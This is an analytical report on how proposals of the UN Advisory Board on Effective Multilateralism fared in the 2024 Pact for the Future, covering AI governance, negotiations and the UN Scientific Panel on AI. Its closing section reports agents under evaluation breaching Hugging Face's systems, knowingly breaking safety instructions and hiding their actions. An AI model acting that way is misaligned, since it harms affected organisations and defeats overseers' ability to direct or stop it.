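# The UN High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism and the Pact for the Future: which of its proposals survived

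## What the Board was asked to do and what it proposed, 2021 to 2023

In 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the twelve members of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Board) to suggest how countries could better manage the problems they share. Multilateralism means cooperation among many states through common rules and institutions. The Board reported in April 2023. In September 2024, the UN's member states adopted the Pact for the Future (the Pact), a non-binding text of 56 actions, at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of heads of state and government in New York. The Pact's two annexes are the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), which includes an objective on governing artificial intelligence (AI), and the Declaration on Future Generations (the Declaration).

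The Board's report and the Pact cover many of the same subjects, from AI to Security Council reform. But people at the UN were already discussing many of the ideas they share before the Board first met, so an idea's presence in both documents does not show that the Pact took it from the Board.

### Where the Board came from

On 21 September 2020, member states adopted the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the commemoration of the 75th anniversary of the United Nations* (2020) without a vote. Its twelve commitments include improving digital cooperation and reviving talks on Security Council reform (United Nations, 2020). Leaders also asked the Secretary-General to report back with recommendations within about a year.

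Guterres replied with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a sixty-page report with proposals on subjects from vaccines to outer space. Much of it depends on the idea of a global public good, something that concerns the welfare of humanity as a whole and that no state can adequately provide alone, such as peace or the control of pandemics. Guterres thought that governing these goods better would take new resolve and new ways of working rather than new institutions. He proposed a Summit of the Future to reach agreement on what to do, and said he would ask a board led by former heads of state and government to identify where governance most needed improving.

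The Board advised the Secretary-General, who can put ideas before governments but cannot make their decisions. The United Nations press release announcing the appointments, *Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism*, describes the Board's recommendations as non-binding and intended to inform member states' deliberations at the Summit, which Guterres then hoped to hold in 2023. States later negotiated the Summit's texts themselves, working from drafts by pairs of ambassadors known as co-facilitators.

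### Members, task and secretariat

Guterres announced the Board on 18 March 2022, according to the Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers. The co-chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, president of Liberia from 2006 to 2018 and a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, and Stefan Löfven, prime minister of Sweden from 2014 to 2021. The other ten members were:

- Xu Bu, a former Chinese ambassador and head of the China Institute of International Studies
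- Poonam Ghimire, a climate activist from Nepal
- Jayati Ghosh, an Indian economist
- Donald Kaberuka of Rwanda, a former president of the African Development Bank
- Azza Karam of Egypt, head of the interfaith organisation Religions for Peace
- Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer on technology, media and society
- Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then a senior minister in Singapore
- Anne-Marie Slaughter, head of the American think tank New America and a former policy planner at the US State Department
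- Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, founder of the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank
- Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia

Nobody on the list was an AI researcher, though Nyabola had written a book on digital politics.

*A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), the report of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, reprints the Board's terms of reference. The Board's main tasks were to identify areas of common interest where governance most needed improving and to propose options, taking account of existing institutions and law. Its report was to inform states' deliberations ahead of the Summit. In the terms, Guterres also encouraged the Board to build on the specific proposals in *Our Common Agenda*, so the overlap between the two documents is deliberate.

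The Centre for Policy Research at the United Nations University, the UN's own academic institution, served as the Board's secretariat. The United Nations University's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023) states that the Centre's staff carried out research and drafted the report, working closely with the Secretary-General's Executive Office. The Board was formally independent, but it was developing that office's agenda, and in the report the Board thanked a team there for support and guidance.

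The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Advisory Body) has a similar name but was a separate UN panel of experts, which dealt only with AI and made its own proposals to governments. The Board covered global governance as a whole, and its recommendations on AI and autonomous weapons fill little more than a page.

### AI, data and autonomous weapons

The Board grouped its recommendations under six "shifts". They cover trust and participation in the UN system; the environment and clean energy; finance, including debt relief and voting power at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund; digital technology and data; peace and security; and early action against emerging dangers such as pandemics and organised crime. The Board listed AI among the emerging dangers but placed the commission that would have handled it under digital technology.

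The Board believed that the unregulated growth of transformative AI posed risks that were "massive – even existential". National and regional efforts to govern AI were multiplying, but the Board saw five problems. Standards and approaches differed seriously from region to region. Low- and middle-income countries had no meaningful part in these efforts, which could leave them further behind technologically. Governance developed so slowly that the international system lagged far behind the private sector. States and non-state groups could misuse the same technology for military ends. Finally, different fields discussed AI separately, so people working on development or climate often took it up without considering its effects on peace and security.

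The Board proposed a cautious remedy. It asked the Summit to commit to "agreeing on a timeline" for a global architecture covering the design, development and use of AI, based on common standards. It suggested no dates, and it did not recommend a treaty on AI or a new agency. Governments, companies and civil society would hold a series of dialogues under UN auspices to produce definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global AI risks. The Board wanted them to start from existing technical standards and from the recommendation on AI ethics that the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had adopted in November 2021. In an endnote, the Board mentioned but did not adopt a bolder proposal from a student, Jason Housenloy, for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to oversee AI norms.

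It also suggested linking this process to a fund for research and preparedness on existential risks from ungoverned AI. It made this suggestion in one sentence, without giving an amount or indicating who would pay.

The Board proposed holding the AI dialogues in a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization. The Commission would have four areas of responsibility: human rights in the digital age, data governance, inclusive and sustainable digitalization, and what the Board called a knowledge function. Under the last of these, it would regularly assess and publish the scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence on digital development, including how to define and measure digital harms. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports assess climate science for governments. The Board thought a climate movement would be inconceivable without those reports,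 and found no equivalent for digital technology. A scientific advisory board that Guterres had proposed would report regularly to the Commission on how AI was evolving.

States, companies and civil society would sit on the Commission, which might absorb the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum. The Board insisted, perhaps with Guterres's view of new institutions in mind, that the aim was to focus existing efforts rather than add a body to "an already cluttered landscape". It did set a deadline for this proposal: states were to use the Compact to set up a task force, which would write the Commission's terms of reference by a UN meeting on the information society in 2025.

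The Board wanted states to launch an International Decade for Data, again through the Global Digital Compact. A core group of governments and other interested parties would draft principles on the use, flow and protection of data, which states could adopt before the end of 2030 as a Global Data Compact. This would be a later and narrower agreement than the similarly named Global Digital Compact. It would not be legally binding at first, though the Board thought it might eventually become the blueprint for a treaty.

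The Board made two proposals about weapons. The first concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. States had been discussing these systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The Board saw broad agreement there that humans must keep control, but it described the forum as deadlocked. It therefore suggested that the Summit could set a deadline for draft regulations, and that the General Assembly would take the matter over if the deadline passed. It named no year for the deadline. The second proposal urged states to consider a global ban on nuclear launches that no human controls, building on commitments some states had already made.

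### Consensus, future generations and security

The Board argued that consensus in many UN settings has come to mean that nobody objects, so a few states can stop a measure that most others want. It blamed this for stalling nuclear disarmament, holding back a fairer system of global finance, and obstructing action on the environment. The Conference on Disarmament, where states negotiate on strategic weapons, had made little progress in 25 years, and a single country's objection could stop its work.

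The Board accepted that consensus can protect against abuses of power, and it wanted negotiators to make every effort to agree unanimously. But it asked the Summit to identify key processes that would use other decision rules. One option was a qualified majority, such as two thirds. Another was a double majority, which requires a majority by two measures, such as the number of members and their financial shares. A third was to redefine consensus so that it no longer required unanimity.

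In a body that works by consensus, a state that benefits from its power to block can also block a change to majority voting, and the Board offered no way round this. Winning a vote also does not oblige the losing states to join the resulting treaty. When the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons became binding on its members in early 2021, no state with nuclear weapons had joined it, though Guterres called its entry into force an extraordinary achievement in *Our Common Agenda*. Majority voting would therefore help more with agreements that are useful without the objectors than with those meant to change the objectors' conduct.

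The Board wanted recognition of the rights of future generations to be at the centre of the Summit's outcome. It called people not yet born the most excluded group in the multilateral system. It proposed combining recognition with institutions that plan for the long term and a way of holding governments and others to their commitments. The Board also supported an Envoy for Future Generations with a broad mandate to hold the UN system to account and the resources to analyse long-term trends.

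To reform the Security Council, the Board wanted the Summit to announce a conference to review the UN Charter. It asked for an expansion that favoured underrepresented regions, but did not name new members or propose an exact number of seats. It also asked for tighter limits on the veto, and wanted the General Assembly to take up a threat immediately whenever the Council could not or would not act. A review conference can propose changes, but any amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, whose veto the Board hoped to limit.

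The Board proposed giving the Peacebuilding Commission, which advises on helping countries avoid a relapse into war, powers to investigate and decide, closer ties to the international lenders, and a mandate that includes the security effects of climate change. These changes could lead to the Commission becoming a Peacebuilding Council. The Board also called on every nuclear-armed state to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, with independent verification, and called for a date for abolishing the weapons. It suggested 2045, a century after their first use, but conceded that such a step might seem unrealistic.

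### Which ideas were new

Some of these recommendations endorse or extend what Guterres had proposed two years earlier. The Board wrote that it "strongly supports" his intention to appoint the Envoy. In other cases, comparing the documents shows that the Board drew on his proposals.

| Subject | What Guterres proposed in 2021 | What the Board added in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy for Future Generations | A Special Envoy to represent people born over the coming century | A broad mandate to hold the UN system to account, and resources |
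| Status of future generations | A declaration specifying duties towards them | Recognition of their rights |
| Nuclear weapons | Stronger commitments not to use them and a time frame for elimination | No first use, and 2045 as a possible date |
| Autonomous weapons | Internationally agreed limits | A deadline, then a transfer to the General Assembly |
| Peacebuilding Commission | A role in more places and on more subjects | Powers to investigate and decide, and possible conversion into a Council |
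| Digital technology | A Global Digital Compact, which might also promote regulation of AI | The digital commission, the data compact and the AI timeline |

The Board presented several other recommendations as its own: the fund for AI risk research, the Decade for Data, majority voting and the Charter review conference. Even these may not have been new, since the co-chairs wrote that many of their recommendations had been developed over years in networks of governments, private organisations and activists. In an endnote, the Board credited the Peacebuilding Council to Madeleine Albright, the former US secretary of state, and Ibrahim Gambari, a Nigerian diplomat, who had proposed it in 2015. The proposal for an Envoy is also older than the table suggests, because Guterres was building on one his predecessor had made in 2013.

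### Comparing the proposals with the Pact

This report grades each proposal as kept, weakened or dropped in the Pact and its annexes. A proposal counts as kept if states agreed to the measure in substance, even in different words. It counts as weakened if they took up the idea but removed something that gave it force, such as a date, a power, a source of funding or a firm commitment to act. It counts as dropped if they left the measure out, even if they mentioned its subject. For example, a proposal to set a date for disarmament would count as dropped if the Pact said only that disarmament is important.

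This report grades each proposal against what the Board asked for, and the Board made some requests more firmly than others. It wanted the Summit to "commit" to an AI timeline, but wrote only that states should "consider" a ban on nuclear launches outside human control. A Pact that invited states to consider such a ban would fully match the Board's request.

Similarity between the Pact and the Board's report is not enough to show that the Board influenced the Pact. If the Pact provides for an envoy for future generations, for example, its drafters could have taken the idea from the Board, from *Our Common Agenda*, from the 2013 proposal or from governments that already had such an office, and the wording alone may not show which. The Secretary-General also sent states his own policy briefs before the Summit, and the AI Advisory Body worked on some of the same questions as the Board. The Board's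 secretariat worked so closely with the Secretary-General's office that ideas could pass in either direction, so a brief that resembles the Board's report might have influenced it, been influenced by it, or neither.

Details that no earlier document contains are better evidence of the Board's influence. A deadline after which the issue of autonomous weapons would pass to the General Assembly is more telling than a general call to regulate them. A record of a drafter or delegation taking a passage from the Board would be stronger evidence still. Despite the lack of such a record, the Board may have had an effect, since diplomats often use ideas without citing them, and an ambitious proposal that states reject can still make a milder one look reasonable. Such effects are possible here but very hard to demonstrate from the texts.

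## How the texts were negotiated, October 2022 to September 2024

No member of the Board had a vote on the Pact. A Board proposal survived only if the diplomats drafting the texts included it and no government objected firmly enough to make them remove it.

### Three texts and their drafts

States negotiated the Pact, the Compact and the Declaration in three parallel sets of talks. For each, the President of the General Assembly appointed two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to write the drafts, chair the meetings and look for wording that no state would block. The first co-facilitators began work in October 2022. Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia led the talks on the Pact. Sweden led those on the Compact, first with Rwanda and later with Zambia, and Jamaica and the Netherlands led those on the Declaration. When the Assembly's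 president confirmed these pairs in October 2023, the Compact and the Declaration were still only "potential annexes", according to Global Policy Watch's *2024 Summit of the Future* (2023), a fact sheet from two civil society groups that monitor the UN.

The Assembly had decided in September 2022 that states must agree on the Pact "in advance by consensus", before their leaders arrived in New York. Co-facilitators often test for consensus with a silence procedure, in which they send every government a draft and a deadline for objections. If no state objects in time, the draft counts as agreed. A state that objects "breaks silence", usually on particular paragraphs, and the talks reopen.

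States used the silence procedure a year before the Summit, while they were still deciding what the Pact should cover. The UN General Assembly's *Draft decision (rev.3)* (2023), dated 15 August, proposed an introduction and five chapters, with a list of topics for each. States broke silence on six of the topics. Some also complained that the draft did not mention the intergovernmental character of the UN or "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that states impose without Security Council approval. The Assembly then adopted a decision that settled the chapter titles and structure.

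The drafts themselves came in 2024. Most of the dates below come from the United Nations list of the co-facilitators' letters.

| Stage | The Pact | The Compact | The Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ("zero") draft | 26 January | 1 April | 26 March |
| First revision | 14 May | 15 May | 31 May |
| Second revision | 17 July | Between May and July | 2 July |
| Third revision, under silence | 27 August | July | 13 August |
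| Result | States broke silence | States broke silence | States broke silence |

States broke silence on all three texts the first time. Veni (2024) reported in a message to an internet governance mailing list that states would return to the disputed parts of the Compact on 19 August. According to SDG News, states could not agree on several paragraphs of the Declaration. IISD's *Silence broken on Summit of the Future outcomes, talks continue* (2024) reported that the UN announced on 5 September that silence on the Pact had also been broken.

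The fourth revision of the Pact followed on 13 September. Yang, the Cameroonian president of the new Assembly session, gave states until 5 p.m. on Monday 16 September to object (Yang, 2024). States objected to both this revision and the fifth, by which time the Summit was only days away.

### What the co-facilitators could decide

By the end of 2023, delegations had sent Leendertse and Gertze more than 80 submissions, totalling about 620 pages, and outside groups had sent almost 500 more. In their letter presenting the zero draft, the United Nations' *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024), the two ambassadors said they had based the draft on the delegations' submissions but acknowledged that they "could not include every issue". They said the draft decision of August 2023 had also guided them. States had broken silence on parts of that decision, so a topic could reach the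 zero draft even though some governments had already opposed it.

Defending an idea already in the zero draft was easier than persuading the co-facilitators to add a missing one. Delegations had their first chance to do either in February, when they commented on the draft in general and then chapter by chapter. A second reading, paragraph by paragraph, ran from 21 February to 6 March, and a third from the spring until 27 June.

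In May, Leendertse and Gertze stopped inviting written submissions and told delegations that "negotiations will take place in the room". In their July letter, also entitled *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024), they ruled out new issues and new actions. After that, any Board proposal missing from the second revision had little chance of being added.

The co-facilitators also worded the compromises. They wrote in August that the third revision included many of the "bridging proposals" that delegations had offered to settle disputes, and they added text on the Security Council from separate talks. That revision had 60 actions, according to the United Nations letter that accompanied it, and the adopted Pact had 56, so the co-facilitators removed or merged some actions in the last four weeks. They called the fourth revision their "best possible effort" to reconcile the remaining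 differences (quoted in IISD's *Updated programme for the Summit of the Future available*), in effect telling governments that the bargaining was nearly over.

The co-facilitators could not make states agree. They had hoped to place the Pact under the silence procedure by early August but were more than two weeks late, and states then forced two further revisions.

Almost all of these meetings were closed. The drafts show when a phrase entered or left the text, but no public transcript shows which delegation asked for the change or where it got the idea. This is a large part of why the Board's influence is hard to establish.

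### How the Board's ideas could reach the negotiators

The clearest route from the Board's report to the Pact ran through Leendertse and Gertze, who read the report and asked governments what to take from it nine months before they wrote the zero draft. On 18 April 2023, the day the report was published, they invited governments to discuss it with the Board on 27 and 28 April. In the United Nations' *Invitation to Member States to informal consultations* (2023), they asked which recommendations states wanted to develop further for the Summit. The Board's co-chairs gave a copy of the report the same day to Csaba Kőrösi, then the Assembly's president, who said it reinforced his office's approach, according to the United Nations' *Noon Briefing Highlights* (2023).

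Some governments welcomed the Board's report without committing to its proposals. In *Informal Consultations on the Summit of the Future*, New Zealand's ambassador, Schwalger, called the report thoughtful and said it was at least "a menu of options", though "we won't all love everything" in it. Malovrh (2023), speaking for Slovenia, praised a "truly comprehensive set of recommendations", which former Slovenian president Danilo Türk had helped to write.

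The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that often negotiates jointly with China, was much less receptive. De Armas García (2023), in *Statement on behalf of Group of 77 and China*, complained that the Board had taken months to write the report, while governments had only days to respond and needed time to study its many new concepts. She said nothing in the report would enter the Pact automatically, and she wanted such meetings to count as briefings rather than consultations. States had not yet decided what the Summit would cover, and the Group thought that discussing particular proposals first would prejudge the outcome.

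These were mostly objections to procedure, but the Group's members had also had doubts about the Board's subject. Guterres had originally planned a board on global public goods. *Von ›UN75‹ zum Zukunftsgipfel* (Yusuf and Siddiqui, 2024), an article in a German journal on the UN, reports that some members disputed what that term meant and who would govern such goods, and that he changed the board's name to refer to effective multilateralism. Some developing countries responded favourably to the Board's recommendations, however. Seychelles welcomed them in September 2023, and two weeks later Morocco, speaking for a group of middle-income countries, called them pragmatic.

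The Board's secretariat, the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), kept promoting the report after its publication. UNU-CPR's *Summit of the Future* describes briefs and technical notes written for the UN and its member states on AI, data, peacebuilding and the environment. The Centre also helped organise events in Peru, Ethiopia, China and Egypt. On the eve of the Summit, it held a discussion of AI with the co-facilitators of the Compact. This was too late to alter the text, but it shows that the Centre's staff had access to the people writing it.

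### The Secretary-General's policy briefs

In 2023 Guterres put suggestions for the Summit to governments more directly, in eleven policy briefs. They covered future generations, a UN response to global shocks, young people, measures of progress beyond GDP, digital technology, the integrity of public information, international finance, outer space, peace, education and the modernisation of the UN. Several of these were also major subjects of the Board's report.

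The briefs had some advantages over the report. Guterres could present them to states himself, as he did with three of them in June 2023, and each dealt with a subject on which he wanted a decision. In April, the European Union had already shown more support for the briefs than for the report. Skoog (2023), in *EU Statement*, said that the Board had "shed fresh light" on gaps in governance and that the EU looked forward to discussing its findings. He gave the EU's "strong support" to the proposals planned for the briefs, although the EU had not yet seen them.

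Yusuf and Siddiqui argue that the Board's six shifts set the tone for the negotiations and also fed into all eleven briefs. Siddiqui had worked on the Board's recommendations at UNU-CPR, so she was well placed to know but was not a detached observer.

The dates support only part of this claim. Guterres outlined the eleven briefs to governments in February 2023, according to notes by the Stimson Center (2023), an American think tank. The briefs on future generations, global shocks and young people were out by 20 April, two days after the Board's report, so the published report cannot have shaped them. It could have shaped the later ones on digital technology, finance and peace. The Board and the Secretary-General's Executive Office, which had commissioned the report, could also have shared unpublished drafts with each other at any time.

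### The secretariat's claim of influence

After the Summit, UNU-CPR's *Shaping the future of global governance* made the broader claim that the Board's recommendations are "reflected in many of the actions" in the Pact. It also states that the Centre had promoted them at more than 70 international events. The Centre had helped to write the recommendations, so it was judging its own work.

It supports the claim with a list that pairs actions in the Pact with its own publications. Most of the pairs have little in common beyond their subject. For example, the Centre matches the Board's Decade for Data with the first four objectives of the Compact, without showing that states agreed to such a decade. It also matches the Pact's promise on youth, peace and security with a study it had not yet published, which therefore cannot have been a source for the Pact.

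According to the list, the Centre also gave research support to the AI Advisory Body, the separate UN panel on AI. If the Compact resembles the proposals of both groups, the same researchers may have carried an idea from one to the other.

The 70 events gave diplomats many chances to hear the Board's ideas, but the Centre names no delegation that changed its position as a result.

### What governments resisted

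The most persistent dispute concerned development. Guterres had wanted to hold the Summit of the Future in 2023, alongside a summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, which states had set in 2015 to reduce poverty, disease and other problems by 2030. Many governments wanted to spend their limited time and staff on the goals that year, and states moved the Summit of the Future to 2024. By then the UN was reporting that only 17% of the targets were on track. The Group of 77 wanted the Pact to speed up work on the goals and to avoid creating processes that duplicated existing ones. The second demand was a potential obstacle to the several new bodies the Board had proposed.

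Developing countries also wanted the Pact to affirm "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle states adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. It holds that all countries must protect the environment but richer ones must do more, because they have caused more of the damage and have more money to repair it. Many developed countries accepted the principle for climate change but opposed extending it to sustainable development in general. According to Amani Africa, an African policy institute, the opponents conceded late in the talks because they feared the negotiations would collapse. It credits Uganda, then chair of the Group of 77, and Pakistan with securing the concession.

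African governments had further demands, including permanent seats on the Security Council and more voting power at the International Monetary Fund. An expert panel set up by Amani Africa and Namibia also recommended cheaper loans and an independent authority to deal with government debts. Namibia was therefore sponsoring reform proposals while its ambassador helped draft the Pact. African states formed the largest regional bloc in the Assembly. Amani Africa believes that they used the bloc's size well, but that the Pact gave them much less on finance than they needed.

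The United States and its allies were the main obstacle there. They reportedly argued that the UN was the wrong place to negotiate financial questions. The United States said it wanted to reform the development banks, but within the banks themselves, where votes depend largely on financial contributions. The Pact calls for developing countries to have a stronger voice in these institutions but leaves the changes to the institutions' own governing bodies. *The UN Pact for the Future*, from Belgium's Egmont Institute, points out that the UN has no authority over those decisions and that this lets the countries with the most votes resist a loss of power. The Board had asked for changes to the same voting rules, which put it on the side of the developing countries.

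The last objection to break silence was also about money. Global Policy UN Watch's *Special Edition* (2024) reports that Pakistan, on behalf of the Like-Minded Group, objected to three paragraphs of the fifth revision, which concerned differentiated responsibilities, the restructuring of government debt, and finance for development and climate action. The group's sixteen members included China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Russia.

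Russia objected to how the co-facilitators had run the talks, and it feared that the Pact would give the UN grounds to interfere in countries' internal affairs. Some delegations had raised a related worry in August 2023, when they asked that the Pact mention the UN's intergovernmental character.

### The adoption on 22 September 2024

Leaders gathered on a Sunday morning without knowing whether the Pact would pass. When Yang invited them to adopt it, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, asked him to postpone the decision until states had agreed on the whole text. If Yang refused, Russia would propose an amendment adding a sentence that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

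Article 2(7) of the UN Charter already states the principle in almost the same words, but repeating it in the Pact could have given governments a reason to reject any action that touched on their domestic policies. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Vershinin as presenting the amendment for Belarus, Nicaragua and Russia. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) also lists Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela among the amendment's sponsors.

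Vershinin objected mainly to the procedure. He said there had been "essentially no intergovernmental negotiations" on the Pact. In his view, the co-facilitators had included what Western countries dictated to them and had decided "like autocrats" what to keep or leave out. He added that no member of the UN was satisfied with the result.

The Republic of the Congo responded on behalf of the African states. It thanked the co-facilitators for bringing governments through "very complex, difficult negotiations" and argued that the world needed to show unity. It said the amendment would not help anyone achieve their hopes for the Summit and asked the Assembly to take no action on it. Mexico and Cameroon supported the request.

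In a no-action motion, states decide whether to vote on a proposal at all. This suited the African group because many governments that value non-interference could support the motion without voting against a principle in the Charter. It also protected the compromises in the rest of the text, since any state unhappy with what it had gained might otherwise have followed Russia in proposing an amendment.

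The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future* (2024) reports applause in the hall. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. Mwangi and colleagues give the same figures but describe it as a vote on the amendment itself. Of the fifteen other members of the Like-Minded Group, only Iran, Nicaragua and Syria voted with Russia. Most of the states that had held out over development and finance a few days earlier were unwilling to risk the Pact over Russia's complaint.

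The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, according to the official entry for the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). A text can pass this way even if some states dislike it, as long as none insists on a vote. The Board had criticised consensus for letting a few states block what most others want, and here the majority used a procedural vote to prevent that.

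Vershinin was wrong to claim that there were no real negotiations. Delegations went through the zero draft paragraph by paragraph, and their objections forced repeated revisions. Western countries did not dictate the text either, since several had resisted the wording on differentiated responsibilities and lost. His complaint about the co-facilitators' power has more substance, because they chose what went into the zero draft and refused new issues from July. He also had a point about the rules, since the Assembly had required agreement in advance and Russia had not agreed.

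But a strict reading of that requirement would have let one country block a text that had taken almost two years to prepare and that most others were ready to accept. Russia also weakened its own case by not forcing a vote on the Pact after it lost the motion.

Russia distanced itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact. Vershinin said the next day that provisions that had not achieved consensus imposed no obligations on Russia, according to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024). Argentina, which had not voted with Russia, also distanced itself from the Pact's commitments. The Pact is not legally binding, so neither government had legal obligations under it.

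## What became of the AI proposals, from the 2023 report to 2026

The Board made eleven main proposals on digital technology, AI and automated weapons. In the Pact and the Compact, states kept one, weakened three and dropped seven. The one they kept was for regular scientific assessments, though they limited it to AI. By the time states began drafting, the AI Advisory Body had made a similar proposal that was closer to what they adopted, so the survival of the Board's proposal is weak evidence of the Board's influence.

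| What the Board proposed | What states adopted in September 2024 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A timeline for a global AI architecture | Cooperation to make existing approaches compatible | Dropped |
| UN dialogues to produce AI definitions and standards | A Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with no task of writing standards | Weakened |
| Regular scientific assessments of digital technology | An independent scientific panel on AI | Kept, for AI only |
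| A fund for research on existential risks from AI | A request for ways to finance AI capacity-building | Dropped |
| A Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization | Support for existing forums, and plans for a UN coordinating office | Dropped |
| Wider mandates for international courts over digital threats | Nothing | Dropped |
| An International Decade for Data | Nothing | Dropped |
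| A Global Data Compact by 2030 | A working group that may suggest principles | Weakened |
| A data hub for crises | A general promise to develop data systems for disasters | Dropped |
| A deadline for draft rules on autonomous weapons, then a transfer to the General Assembly | Urgent discussions in the existing forum, with no deadline | Weakened |
| Considering a ban on nuclear launches outside human control | Nothing | Dropped |

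### The timeline, the dialogues and the standards

States did not agree on the global AI architecture that the Board had wanted, or on a timeline for developing it. They dealt with AI mainly in the Compact's fifth objective, on international AI governance. In the text that the UN circulated for adoption, they said they would complement existing work by governments, regional organisations and others. They set themselves four aims, all of which a government could pursue without accepting any common rule: to assess where AI is heading, to make different approaches to governing it compatible, to help developing countries use and govern it, and to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight.

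The Board's proposal for UN dialogues on AI fared better. In the Compact, states committed to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested parties. But they did not ask it to produce definitions or standards, and they decided it would meet "in the margins of" existing UN conferences. The Board wanted the dialogues to start a process leading to common rules, but the Global Dialogue is a place to exchange views.

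The Board had expected the UN dialogues to add new standards on safety and responsible practice. States instead called on the organisations that already write AI standards to collaborate on "interoperable" ones, meaning standards that work together across countries and systems. They asked that these standards uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights.

One detail of the Board's advice did reach the Compact, in which states said they would take into account UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. But UNESCO's members had all adopted that recommendation themselves, so they would have known about it without the Board.

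### Where the Scientific Panel came from

The most substantial AI commitment in the Compact was to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its members would come from many disciplines and all parts of the world, and would assess the evidence on AI's effects, risks and opportunities. States left the details to a further negotiation, led by two new co-facilitators. That negotiation ended on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly established the Panel in resolution 79/325, according to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The resolution limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

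The Panel resembles the Board's proposed knowledge function, but it covers only AI and consists of independent experts. The Board wanted assessments of digital technology in general, carried out within a commission that would have included states, companies and civil society.

The AI Advisory Body's proposals matched the Compact more closely. Its interim report of December 2023 listed the functions that global AI governance should perform, the first being to regularly assess AI's future directions and implications and the second to make governance efforts interoperable. The first of the Compact's four aims is to "assess the future directions and implications" of AI systems, and the second is to support interoperability. The order and wording are so similar that coincidence is unlikely.

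The dates also fit, since the interim report appeared about three months before the Compact's first draft of 1 April 2024. The AI Advisory Body's final report recommended both an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but it was published on 19 September 2024, three days before the Summit adopted the Compact. It therefore cannot explain the course of the talks, although the Body could have shared its thinking with negotiators earlier.

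The Board could still have had an indirect effect. It published its report eight months before the AI Advisory Body's interim report, and its secretariat, which also gave that body research support, could have passed the idea on. But the idea was older than either group. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The AI Advisory Body is the most likely immediate source of the Scientific Panel, and the Board was at most one of several groups that made the idea familiar.

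### The Panel's first year

The Panel's 40 members first met in New York on 3 March 2026. Their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue was due to begin in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security, human rights and children, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel warned that good AI policy depends on evidence, but that governments that wait for firm evidence may miss their chance to prevent harm. Bengio said there was no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. The Panel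 also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can perform was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

The Panel's role is close to what the Board wanted from its knowledge function. The Board had argued that governments could not build good digital institutions without a clear, regularly updated account of the risks and opportunities. The Panel gives them such an account of AI, but it cannot make them act on it.

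The UN AI panel's authority will depend partly on whether both governments and scientists trust it. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, discussed this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence for their findings to be credible. Oweke thinks the panels on climate change and biodiversity show that balancing these needs well can lead to collective action, but that institutions lose their authority when they fail to maintain that balance.

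Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the preliminary report had already failed to be neutral. The Panel based its definition of AI on earlier ones from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and from the European Union's AI Act. In Salvaggio's view, its revisions further obscured the people who design and train AI systems. The report does state elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, but lawmakers often borrow definitions, and one that leaves out developers could make it harder to decide who is liable for harm.

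On 21 September 2026, the Panel released its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that can bring this about: an AI system has a goal that people did not intend, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

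The first lesson the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Stopping one incident therefore did not show that people could control more capable agents. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. It pointed to practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but warned that these might not be enough.

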